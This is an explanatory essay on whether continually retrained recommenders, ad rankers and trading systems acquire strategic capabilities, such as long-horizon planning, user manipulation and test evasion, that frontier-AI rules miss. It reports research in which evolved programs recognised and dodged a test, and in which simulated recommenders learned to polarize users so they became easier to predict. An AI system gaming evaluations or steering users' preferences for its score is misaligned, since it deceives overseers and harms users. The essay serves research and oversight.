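# Do Continually Retrained Recommendation, Advertising, Trading and Logistics Systems Gain Strategic Capabilities That Frontier AI Rules Miss?

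## What are these systems, and what would count as a strategic capability?

Recommendation, advertising, pricing, trading and logistics systems are machine-learning programs that companies use to make very large numbers of small decisions, such as which video plays next, which ad fills a slot, what a seat costs and which courier takes an order. Each is built around a model, a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters) a computer fits to data. A production system is one in live commercial use. Companies run these systems for years and repeatedly retrain them on data from the systems' own operation.

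Lawmakers usually class recommendation, advertising, trading and logistics systems as predictive AI. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a legislative hearing, gives Netflix's suggestions as an example of predictive AI and contrasts them with generative models such as the one behind ChatGPT. It treats predictive decision tools as narrow and fairly simple, with discrimination and plain error as the main dangers. It raises deceptive behaviour as a concern about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The newest AI safety laws make roughly the same distinction. This distinction is sensible for a model trained once, but less obviously so for one that a company retrains every night for a decade, keeping whichever design scores best. That process might produce strategic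 behaviour that nobody designed, in systems the new laws were not written to cover.

The systems fall into four families. A recommendation system ranks items for a user. *TransX Technical Report* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at LinkedIn that handles about 20,000 requests a second, each with roughly 500 to 1,200 candidate items. The ranking model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, and a separate selection policy picks the few that appear on screen. Ad optimization adds a paying third party. For example, a shoe retailer bids for a slot in a feed, the model estimates the chance that this user will buy after seeing the ad, and the platform ranks the ad using both the bid and the estimate.

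Pricing and trading systems face rivals. A petrol chain's software resets pump prices during the day based on recent sales and nearby competitors' prices, and a market maker's program posts offers to buy and sell a share and revises them as trades come in. Logistics systems match scarce resources to tasks, as when a delivery app assigns orders to couriers. LEAP, the subject of *Look Before You Launch* (2026), is a similar system that is unusually well documented. It chooses the hardware for each job in a large computing fleet.

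### One turn of the retraining cycle

The retraining cycle begins with logging, and *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does this. One stream records what users do, such as clicking or liking, and another records the features, meaning the facts about the user and item that the model had at the time. A program joins the two into training examples. Because someone may buy a product days after seeing it, the program must be able to match an action to features recorded days earlier.

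At LinkedIn, the model scores every candidate item, but users can respond only to what they see, so the log has no training feedback on the many items that are not displayed. The current model therefore determines what the next one can learn about.

LEAP's nightly training run uses the last 30 days of records, about 750,000 job attempts, and holds back the most recent day to measure accuracy. ByteDance's system trains continuously, and every few minutes it sends updated parameters to the machines that serve users.

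Engineers compare a new design with the old one by running an A/B test. They split users at random, give each group one version, and attribute the difference in averages to the version. Xu and colleagues report that their core model raised click-through by 6.02% and conversions by 4.45% over the previous production model. Most gains are far smaller. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a 0.06% gain on a site-wide YouTube metric (interval 0.03% to 0.09%) worth launching. If a hundred such gains held up and compounded, they would come to about 6%, but no single one would have looked worth investigating for side effects.

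The winner then launches, and the log starts to record users' reactions to it. The A/B test compares designs, but nightly or minute-by-minute updates to a design's weights can reach users without another test. For example, when a LEAP run finishes, it redirects a pointer to the new model, which goes live with no code change.

### What the training rewards

Most predictive models are trained by supervised learning. Developers supply inputs with the correct answers, and training adjusts the model until it reproduces those answers, in the hope that it will also be right about new cases (Wang and Barocas, 2025, *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*). In a recommendation feed, the "correct answer" is whether the user clicked.

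Reinforcement learning works from rewards instead. The system acts, receives a number as its reward, and learns which actions lead to high totals. A typical total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ (the discount rate) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. This is one form of myopic training, in which each output earns credit only for its direct result. YouTube's ranker, as Wang and colleagues describe it, is not myopic in this sense, because it estimates the long-term value of a ranking using a reward built from the viewer's session.

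An outer loop, slower than the training runs, compares trained versions and keeps the best. Wang and colleagues describe training and this outer loop as a two-level problem. Given a configuration Φ (the learning algorithm, the network's structure, and the definition of the reward), training finds the weights θ that do best on an engineered stand-in for user satisfaction. The outer loop then looks for the Φ whose trained model does best on the business metrics the company cares about, which take days or weeks to observe. A ranking model can therefore be perfectly myopic while the process that selects it rewards delayed effects, and much of the case for worrying about these systems rests on that difference.

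People used to run the outer loop by hand. At YouTube, agents built on Google's Gemini language models now propose changes, write the code, train the candidates, start live experiments and read the results. They run about 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten for human engineers. Humans supply the initial idea and review the metrics. The agents have also rewritten the reward, adding a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with the site. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes another automated system, which completed 636 model-changing experiments in about 25 days. Of these, 560 beat their baselines offline, and the system's live gains include advertising spend. Some companies restrict their agents more tightly. In *AutoLR* (2026), the agent may edit designated model and configuration code but not the training and evaluation pipeline, so it cannot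 raise its score by changing how the score is calculated.

Several laws test whether they apply to a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for dense neural networks is six FLOP per parameter per token (a small piece of data), so a billion-parameter model that trains on 100 billion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The rule doesn't hold for many ranking models. The ones Liu and colleagues describe take up several terabytes, but most of that is lookup tables for users and items. A short stretch of training updates only a small part of these tables, so a very large model can take little compute to train.

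### Four components of strategic capability

A strategic capability is the ability to gain by planning ahead, anticipating others' reactions, changing one's own future inputs or avoiding checks. It is separate from being good at the task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI in general, between solving technical problems and acting effectively where other agents respond. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that make an algorithmic system more of an agent: freedom in how to reach a goal, direct effect on the world, pursuit of a measurable objective, and long-term planning. A plain click predictor that fills a feed already has a good deal of the first three, but not long-term planning, so the list alone would not separate a strategic ranker from an ordinary one.

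A better general test comes from Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes this as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In practice, the test involves changing what a behaviour leads to, retraining the system, and seeing whether the behaviour changes too, as we would expect of a strategy but not of an accident.

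A system shows **planning over a long horizon** when it gives up a measurable immediate gain, a later gain follows, and the sacrifice disappears when engineers retrain the system without credit for the later gain. A ranker with a discount factor γ above zero may do this because its designers trained it to value later rewards. This is unsurprising, but it still counts as a strategic capability.

**Anticipating others' reactions** is easy to confuse with reacting to them. A pricing program anticipates if it keeps its price high because a cut would lead a rival to cut too. If it only matches the rival's cut afterward, it is reacting. To test for anticipation, researchers can retrain the program from scratch against a rival whose price never changes. If the program still keeps its price high, the rival's response cannot be the reason.

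**Changing one's own future inputs** means scoring better by making users or markets easier to predict, rather than by getting better at predicting them, as intended. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term for the resulting change in the data. Influence alone is weak evidence of this capability, since any feed changes its users somewhat. Stronger evidence is a change that raises the system's score and is larger than would have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues discuss attempts to estimate "natural shifts", the changes that would happen without the recommender, which are hard to estimate because they can't be observed directly while it is in use.

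**Avoiding checks** means behaving differently under inspection. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that systems that competently pursue objectives may take the existence of an evaluation into account. Testers can look for this by presenting the same case with and without signs that it is a test.

A system can evade a test without being clever. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes an experiment by Charles Ofria with self-copying computer programs. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving faster reproduction, so he paused the system at every mutation, timed the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady for a while and then rose. The programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs, which never varied,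 and to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. After Ofria randomised the inputs, the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, which let some of them pass the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction along each line of descent.

Those programs had no concept of an experimenter. A filter, a stable difference between test and real life, and many generations were enough. An A/B test is also a filter, although companies launch far fewer versions than digital evolution breeds. Because it runs on live traffic, there may be no test inputs to recognise. But the test has an end date, so a version whose harmful effects appear later passes without having to detect anything.

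An incentive to behave strategically is weak evidence that a system does so. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of incentive. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the score, and revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience. The third kind is an incentive the learner actually pursues. People who write about feeds and markets often show that an incentive is present and then assume that the learner pursues it.

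### Capability creep and its neighbours

Capability creep occurs when a system gradually gains, over many retrainings, a capability that nobody specified or reviewed. It resembles three more familiar kinds of change.

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines concept drift as unforeseen change over time in the statistical properties of whatever a model predicts. For example, when viewers lose interest in one topic and take up another, a model becomes out of date even though it hasn't changed. Drift is the usual reason for retraining, which creates opportunities for creep, but a model can go out of date without gaining any ability.

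Function creep happens when people find new uses for an existing system. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, gives the example of an employer who starts using an access-control system for company premises to track attendance, possibly without any change to the software.

A planned upgrade adds a capability that someone specified, and usually someone reviewed it. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes regulators' attempts to define the difference between foreseen and unforeseen change. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's scheme for medical software, makers state in advance which model changes they expect and how they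 will control them.

Such schemes handle gradual change badly, because someone has to notice a change before asking whether anyone foresaw it. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that retraining can stay within what the assessment allowed and still alter how people should rely on the system. Comparing each night's model only with the previous night's may miss a large change that a comparison with the model from two years ago would reveal, if that model still exists. LEAP's operators keep old versions only for a limited time.

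### Three explanations and a worked example

A production system's behaviour can shift because people changed the objective, because users or markets changed, or because the system learned a strategy. Real cases mix these causes, and the first and third can be hard to separate. At YouTube, for example, a language model may edit the reward. Such an edit counts as people changing the objective, as long as it is recorded in the configuration and a person reviews the experiment before launch. A learned strategy is one that no recorded objective spells out. Classifying a strategy as learned does not excuse the designers, who Carroll and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both insist remain responsible for what their systems learn.

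Suppose a video feed's average session grows from 30 minutes to 42 over two years. The company retrains the feed nightly and has launched 150 tested changes. The first thing to check is whether casual viewers have left, which would raise the average even if nobody watched for longer. In this example, people who used the feed throughout show the same 12-minute rise.

Since the start, the company has kept a random 1% of users on a plain list of popular videos, and their sessions have grown from 20 minutes to 25. Personal ranking did not directly cause this growth, though better phones or better videos may have. We can therefore attribute about five of the 12 minutes to changes in users and the market. This estimate is rough because it assumes that outside changes add the same number of minutes in both groups, and because creators who tailor videos to the ranking model also change what the 1%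 see.

According to the change log, managers doubled the weight of watch time in the reward in month nine. Engineers retrain the current design with the old weight and test it against the live version. Sessions with the old weight average 39 minutes, three minutes less than with the live version, so the engineers attribute those three minutes to the changed objective.

It would be premature to attribute the remaining four minutes to strategy, because ordinary improvement in prediction could produce them too. Suppose analysts then find that the feed has come to open sessions with episodes of unfinished serials, though no document mentions serials. These episodes draw fewer immediate clicks than the best alternative, but viewers who start one stay longer, so the feed is making the short-term sacrifice that planning requires. The engineers train a copy that gets credit only for the immediate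 response. If the copy drops the serials and loses most of the four minutes, the best explanation is that the original learned this strategy in training, given the long horizon the company chose.

If the copy keeps opening with serials, something other than the ranker's own planning sustains the habit. It may come from logs that earlier versions had already filled with records of serial-watchers, or from the outer loop, where versions that happened to favour serials kept winning tests that rewarded session length. To tell these apart, the engineers would have to work out which of the 150 launches would still have won if the tests had counted only the first video. That would require the company to have kept the old models and the test data.

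## Can retraining teach a system to change the people it predicts?

The video feed example left open whether an outer loop could put a strategy into a system whose training rewards only the next click. Krueger and colleagues tested this on models small enough to work through by hand. They studied auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. In covariate shift, the mix of users changes, as when a news feed bores moderates and keeps partisans. In concept shift, what a given user will click changes, as when readers come to like gossip because the feed keeps showing it to them. Neither is harmful in itself. For example, a collision alarm that works also changes its own data, because drivers who hear it crash less.

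The key question is whether a system changes the people it predicts because doing so improves its score. If partisans are easier to predict than moderates, any model scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive moderates away. Training only on today's predictions hides that incentive, because the departures affect only later predictions, but an outer loop that compares versions of the model after a month can reveal it.

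### Two small tests

In the first test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two numbers at each step. The targets are random draws from normal distributions centred on zero, and the loss is the sum of the two squared errors. The second target always has variance 1. The first has variance σ², unless the learner's guess for the second target on the previous step was above 0.5, in which case the first target is exactly zero.

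The best guess for any single step is zero for both targets, which gives an average loss of 1 + σ². Guessing just above 0.5 for the second target raises its expected loss from 1 to 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, but eliminates the loss on the first target from the next step on. The biased guess therefore gives a lower total loss in the long run whenever σ² exceeds 0.25. With σ² at 1, a learner that always guesses zero has an expected loss of 2 at every step. A learner that biases its guess has an expected loss of 2.25 at the first step and 1.25 at each later step, so its total is lower after two steps.

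Ordinary training does not find this. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts each guess to lower the current loss. If the second guess is g, its expected loss now is 1 + g², which falls as g moves toward zero, however large σ² is. Even if g has reached 0.6, training pushes it back toward zero, although the learner's total loss is lower at 0.6. That reduction appears a step later, in the error on the other target, and the update cannot attribute it to g. In the experiments, learners trained this way passed.

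Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the bottom 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%, including their weights. It then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Learners are ranked by their loss on the last step before each replacement. With σ² at 1, a learner whose second guess has drifted above 0.5 by chance can expect a last-step loss near 1.25, compared with 2 for honest learners, so it tends to be copied. Large populations often failed the test, although the loss function had not changed and each learner was as myopic as before.

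The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point now and takes a full point off the next reward. An agent that always defects averages −½ a step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. With the discount rate γ at zero, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent should defect, and without an outer loop it did. Population-based training made cooperation common, especially when populations were larger and copying was more frequent.

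Surprisingly, this happened even when copying followed every step, so that the outer loop's time horizon was no longer than the agents'. An example in the paper's appendix suggests why. Five agents cooperate and earn 0 until one switches to defection. It earns ½, and the outer loop copies it over a neighbour. On the next step the copy earns ½, but the original earns −½ because it defected earlier. If the example is extended by one more step, both earn −½, so cooperators start to replace them. The outer loop can favour cooperators without adding up rewards over time because agents tend to repeat their actions, so a high reward now is a sign that an agent cooperated one step ago.

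Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that estimates the value of each action, can pick up the same correlation without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learner with γ set to zero kept cooperating most of the time. But to get this result, Krueger and colleagues had to give the agent an artificial memory of mutual defection and start it in a cooperative state. Without this setup, it always learned to defect.

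### A simulated news feed

The same paper also simulates something closer to a product, a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learns from clicks to predict which article a user will choose. The simulation assumes that showing an article raises that user type's interest in the topic, and that users who like what they see come back more often. Twenty recommenders run in parallel, with and without copying, and the outer loop scores them on accuracy alone.

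With copying, accuracy rose faster. Users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests moved further overall. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues stress that the simulation is built so that users shift, so the experiment measures only how much copying adds. Copying increased the shift only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%; below that, users shifted less with copying than with ordinary training. The 60% threshold is specific to this toy simulation, but the result suggests that the effect may be absent in weak predictors and appear as they improve.

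The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners among parallel copies of the environment. If a learner gives up accuracy now to make its audience easier to predict later, a competing learner gets the benefit. Swapping brought behaviour in both small tests back to near normal, except in some runs with ten agents and a copying round at every step, where cooperation still reached 20%. In the news simulation, the copies drift apart as their users change, so swapping moves a model suited to one audience to a different one. This hampered ordinary learning, and swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training.

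### Is a product launch a round of selection?

A company that tests new designs, launches the winner and starts again is doing something similar, especially in how it selects designs. At YouTube, Wang and colleagues have one agent nominate designs using quick offline scores. A second agent uses slower business metrics to choose which designs go to live experiments and when to stop those experiments. Both agents read a shared journal of past results before proposing anything further. A design that made viewers easier to satisfy would have good results in that journal, just as a design that satisfied them better would.

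Some selection accounts for effects that continue after the test ends. Google's *Focus on the Long-Term* measures how people's readiness to click on search ads changes with the ads they have already seen, and predicts this long-run change from short-run metrics. A launch rule based on such predictions selects designs partly by how they change people's behaviour. This seems welcome here, because the quality of earlier ads drove the change, so the rule would favour better ads.

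The simulation is less like real platforms in how many rounds of selection it runs. Copying every ten steps gives the simulated feed 30 rounds in 300 steps, and each round replaces four of the twenty recommenders. A team that launches a new ranker every three weeks would need about 90 weeks to match that. Population-based training also copies weights directly, whereas many outer loops can only change settings. Facebook's engineers have used one of these weaker loops, Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that picks the next settings to try from earlier results. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) reports dozens of such optimizations through randomized experiments, including one on a ranking system. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, describe how the method is limited by the number of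 experiments that can run at once, and add a simulator to supplement them. Platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day, according to Collis in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, but many of these presumably have nothing to do with the ranker.

Noise in live metrics slows selection but doesn't stop it. Suppose the margin of 0.03 points on either side of YouTube's 0.06% gain is a 95% interval. In a test that precise, a design whose only advantage is a strategy worth 0.02% would show a significant gain about one time in four, compared with one time in forty for a design with no advantage. Most strategies of that size would never launch, but over hundreds of tests, designs that have one would launch more often than designs with no advantage.

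Automation raises the number of trials more than their quality. *RecHarness* (2026) attributes low success rates to language models that explore too freely when every trial is resource-intensive and noisy. *AutoRSE* (2026) finds that agents improve recommenders mostly through engineering refinements and rarely through new ideas. Agents are therefore less likely to invent a manipulative reward, but this does little to rule out manipulation that arises through selection, which doesn't require anyone to think of it.

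Human review distinguishes these systems from population-based training, where nobody inspects the learners. *AutoLR* automates the work up to the launch review and leaves the review meeting to people. YouTube's agents work under guardrails, such as a cap on how far a given metric may rise. But reviewers judge by the metrics they are shown, and a more predictable audience would look like a better product in those metrics unless somebody had measured the audience separately.

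Ordinary testing also does a little context swapping by accident. If a company reshuffles users between experiments, many of the users that one version made more predictable go to competing versions in the next test. If both versions train on one shared log, each also learns from changes that the other caused. Both effects weaken selection for strategies that change users slowly for later gains, but they do much less against a strategy that produces gains within a two-week test. The analogy therefore supports a slower and weaker version of what Krueger and colleagues found, and it is strongest for companies that test often, reward long-run metrics and don't track how their users change.

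### What retraining does on its own

Retraining can change people even when nothing selects for it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the formal account. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, as when a bank expects a borrower to default, charges a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely. Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows once the model is in use. The performative risk is

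PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

the average loss ℓ on data Z that the model itself helped to bring about. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower PR. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. Retraining heads for stability, because each round fits the data that the previous model left behind.

Their example of a biased coin also applies to a feed. Half the users are fans of a genre (X = 1) and half are not (X = −1). The model predicts a click with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the users' own leaning and ε is how strongly the prediction influences them. If μ is 0.2, fans click 70% of the time without any influence. Each retraining sets the new θ to μ + ε times the old one. If ε is also 0.2, θ goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.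 Fans then click 75% of the time, as the model predicts.

The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. It predicts that fans will click 83% of the time, but they click only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated forecasts push the click rates of fans and non-fans further apart, and people with stronger leanings are easier to predict.

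Ordinary retraining has therefore moved fans from 70% to 75% without anything like a strategy, and the shift stops once the forecasts come true. Moving them further requires comparing models by their losses after deployment. An A/B test does this if users respond before it ends.

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) splits a new model's performative risk into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part is the loss the model would have on the current data, and the steering part is the change in loss that comes from moving the data. In the paper's example, going from the stable model to the optimal one worsens the learning part by 0.007 and improves the steering part by 0.011. *Performative Power* (2022) draws a matching distinction between training methods, in which supervised learning on historical data optimizes only the learning part, while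 direct optimization of performative risk trades the two parts off.

The distance between the two models depends on the setting. Perdomo and colleagues prove that they are close together when the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a definite bottom) and neither the loss nor the data change too abruptly. They also prove that retraining converges when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model, and that it can fail to converge if any of these conditions is missing. Deep ranking models don't have strongly convex losses, so the guarantees don't cover them. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal and develop algorithms that minimize performative risk directly. Anyone who ran such an algorithm on a feed would be optimizing how it steers users as well as how well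 it predicts them.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model collects never contradict it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows how this can look in practice, using a field experiment on a large short-video platform. Celebrities made videos urging people to go to sleep, and the platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and usage stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

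Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and later updates gave related content more weight. On this reading, the system picked up an existing taste rather than creating one. It also didn't plan anything, since people chose the campaign and the boost. But the experiment does show that retraining on a live product turned a temporary disturbance into a lasting change in behaviour, opposite to the change the campaign's designers intended.

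Testing also has a theoretical weakness. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model that has influenced its existing users will do with the wider population. In its worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while everyone else does the opposite. The paper also proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, so a system that strongly influences its users may have poorer evidence about anyone else.

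### Recommenders that plan

The learners discussed so far were not rewarded for the later effects of their actions. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) rewarded a recommender for such effects and recorded what it learned. They call user tampering learnable when a system can raise its expected reward by influencing users' opinions. A system exploits it if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This second definition is close to the general test for strategy in the previous section, and researchers can apply it exactly in a simulation.

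Their simulated platform makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users range from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking left-wing items, a 10% chance of clicking centrist items and a 10% chance of clicking right-wing items. In the simulation, seeing content from the opposing side makes a partisan more attached to their own side, a rule loosely based on field research into polarization. They trained a Q-learning recommender on these users until its policy settled.

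For a left-wing user, the policy showed centrist and left-wing items in roughly the first quarter, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing items, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing items, which the user now clicked more often. For right-wing users, the pattern was the same with left and right swapped. Centrist users, whom the recommender could not usefully polarize, got centrist items.

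The recommender gives up clicks in the middle that it can more than recover later. By showing seven right-wing items in place of left-wing ones, it loses 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 expected clicks. To recover them over the last 15 recommendations, the user's chance of clicking left-wing items has to rise from 40% to 54%, and in the simulation it can rise as high as 75%.

The same phases appeared with users not involved in training, and repeated training runs produced much the same policy. Yet a crude policy that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the best-performing source earned a similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more concerning, because training produced a tampering policy when a harmless one would have done about as well. It is also mildly encouraging, since a company that ruled out tampering might lose little engagement. However, the crude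 policy is not entirely harmless, because its random recommendations include some from the opposing side, which polarize users a bit too.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines how to measure a recommender's influence on users' preferences before deployment. In its simulation, users' preferences lie on a circle and drift toward what the users expect the feed to offer. Users in some regions of the circle choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. One recommender was trained for immediate engagement, another for engagement over the whole interaction, and a third for the same long-term engagement with a penalty on unwanted preference shifts.

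The penalty scores the items users chose by two sets of preferences. The first is the preferences users started with, and the second is the preferences they would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for natural change.

| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
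| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by concentrating users in one region of the circle, where they chose items they would not have wanted before. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less. The penalty reduced long-horizon engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to where they would otherwise have been.

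A real company couldn't look up its users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. That model overestimated the unpenalized long-horizon recommender's total score across the three measures, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. The model's estimates still put it below the penalized version, and the ranking is what matters for choosing between them. These results come from a simulated world with six possible types of recommendation list, and the researchers say they chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate.

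Later work has mostly broadened the problem rather than settled it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models people whose reward functions can change, so the same event may be good by a person's old preferences and bad by their new ones. It argues that existing alignment techniques can systematically reward questionable influence in such settings. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that modelling choices strongly affect simulation results, and that even large experiments on real users reach opposite conclusions. The simulations in this section show that common learning methods can find strategies for changing people when such strategies exist, but it is still unknown how often they exist for real audiences.

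### The myopia objection

An engineer could reasonably object that none of this describes an ordinary ranker, which estimates the chance of an immediate click on each item and picks from a fixed set of outputs. On this view, the ranker has no incentive to strategize because it predicts only immediate clicks, and no means to do so because it can't write a message or make an argument.

The objection's claim about the future is largely right for a model that trains only on immediate responses and is not selected on delayed ones. Krueger and colleagues' baseline learners passed both tests. Myopic systems still influence people, as the coin example and Carroll and colleagues' myopic recommender show, but they do so without strategy, which is consistent with the objection.

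However, the objection covers fewer systems than it seems to, because some large platforms, including YouTube, already train rankers on longer-run rewards. *RecoMind* (2025) calls moving an industrial pipeline from supervised to reinforcement learning costly and risky, which helps explain why many companies haven't done it. But it also proposes making the move by starting from the existing production model and training in simulation, and reports better results over whole sessions. Where training does stay myopic, selection between versions can reintroduce delayed effects, and the Q-learning result suggests that setting γ to zero may not be enough to keep them out, even without an outer loop.

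The argument that fixed outputs prevent strategic behavior is weaker. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had three outputs and the agent in the prisoner's dilemma had two, but both could carry out a strategy through the order of their outputs. Three sources over 30 recommendations allow about 200 trillion different sequences. Fixed outputs do rule out some tactics, such as composing a lie for a particular user. The three-phase policy needed a record of how the user had responded so far, because without one the recommender could not have told a left-wing user from a right-wing one. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that published designs for reinforcement-learning recommenders routinely include that record, since a system would otherwise have little information for planning ahead for a user.

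## How large and how general have ranking models become?

The recommenders in those simulations were tiny, but the models that choose ads and videos for billions of people now approach large language models in scale, and some started out as language models. Scale matters for strategy because, in Krueger and colleagues' simulated feed, selection increased how much users shifted only among the more accurate recommenders.

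GEM (the Generative Ads Recommendation Model) is the central model behind ads on Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026, Meta said it had trillions of sparse parameters and billions of dense ones, and trained on several thousand of the latest graphics processors. Its training compute had grown fourfold in 12 months. Meta had also doubled utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical maximum arithmetic that goes into the model, to 20–25%, so a doubling of hardware capacity would account for the rest of the growth. Utilization is hard to raise because some people's histories contain hundreds of events and others tens of thousands, and padding them to the same length could waste half the computation.

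### What the trillions of parameters do

A ranking model receives each user and ad as an arbitrary ID number, which it uses to look up a row of learned numbers in a table. A table with a billion rows of 100 numbers holds 100 billion parameters, but scoring one ad for one user reads only two rows, one for the user and one for the ad. Engineers call these parameters sparse because each example uses so few of them. According to Meta, the model overfits if the tables are too large, and unrelated IDs have to share a row if they are too small.

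Dense parameters are the weights of the neural network that combines the rows, and most of them take part in every prediction. A trillion-parameter ranker therefore falls far short of a trillion-parameter language model, because most of its parameters store information about particular people and items. In GEM, dense parameters make up roughly a thousandth of the total. They mainly determine training compute, which a later section estimates for GEM.

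GEM reaches users mainly through hundreds of smaller, faster models. Meta transfers what GEM has learned partly by distillation, which trains a small model to match GEM's predictions as well as users' real responses. Because GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time a small model trains on them, an extra component corrects them using recent outcomes. The small models also take some of GEM's internal representations as inputs and reuse parts of its network. Meta keeps training its large ads models online. A pattern that GEM learns can therefore spread to hundreds of models without anyone changing their code or objectives. An investigator who checked only the change log of one small model, as in the video feed example, would miss the source of the change.

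Meta has also begun to serve very large models directly. Its Adaptive Ranking Model, which launched on Instagram in late 2025, scales to about a trillion parameters and responds in roughly a tenth of a second. Meta reports 3% more ad conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) and a 5% higher click-through rate among targeted users.

### Scaling laws for ranking

A scaling law is an empirical rule for how performance changes as a model, its data or its compute grows. In *LLaTTE*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for one in Meta's ads system. LLaTTE is a transformer, the network design behind modern language models, that reads a user's past actions in order. It has since become part of GEM. The researchers varied the model's depth and width and the length of the user's history, and trained most versions using 128 GPUs and 30 billion examples from live traffic.

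They measured performance by normalized entropy:

NE = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)] ÷ −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

Here yᵢ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, qᵢ is the predicted chance of a click, and p is the overall click rate. The top of the fraction is the model's average error, calculated in a way that weights confident mistakes heavily. The bottom is the error of a model that always predicts p, so that model scores 1 and a perfect model scores 0.

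Xiong and colleagues treat a 0.02% reduction in NE as statistically significant and large enough to affect revenue measurably. If 1% of ads get a click, the denominator of NE is 0.056. A model with an NE of 0.8 then has an average error of 0.04480, and a 0.02% reduction lowers it to 0.04479. No user would notice the difference, but it adds up because Meta ranks ads trillions of times.

NE fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. For the large version of LLaTTE, ten times the compute lowered NE by about 0.1%, or about 0.03% per doubling, which is just above the threshold for a gain that matters. Longer histories gave the steepest improvement, and adding layers helped only once the network was wide enough.

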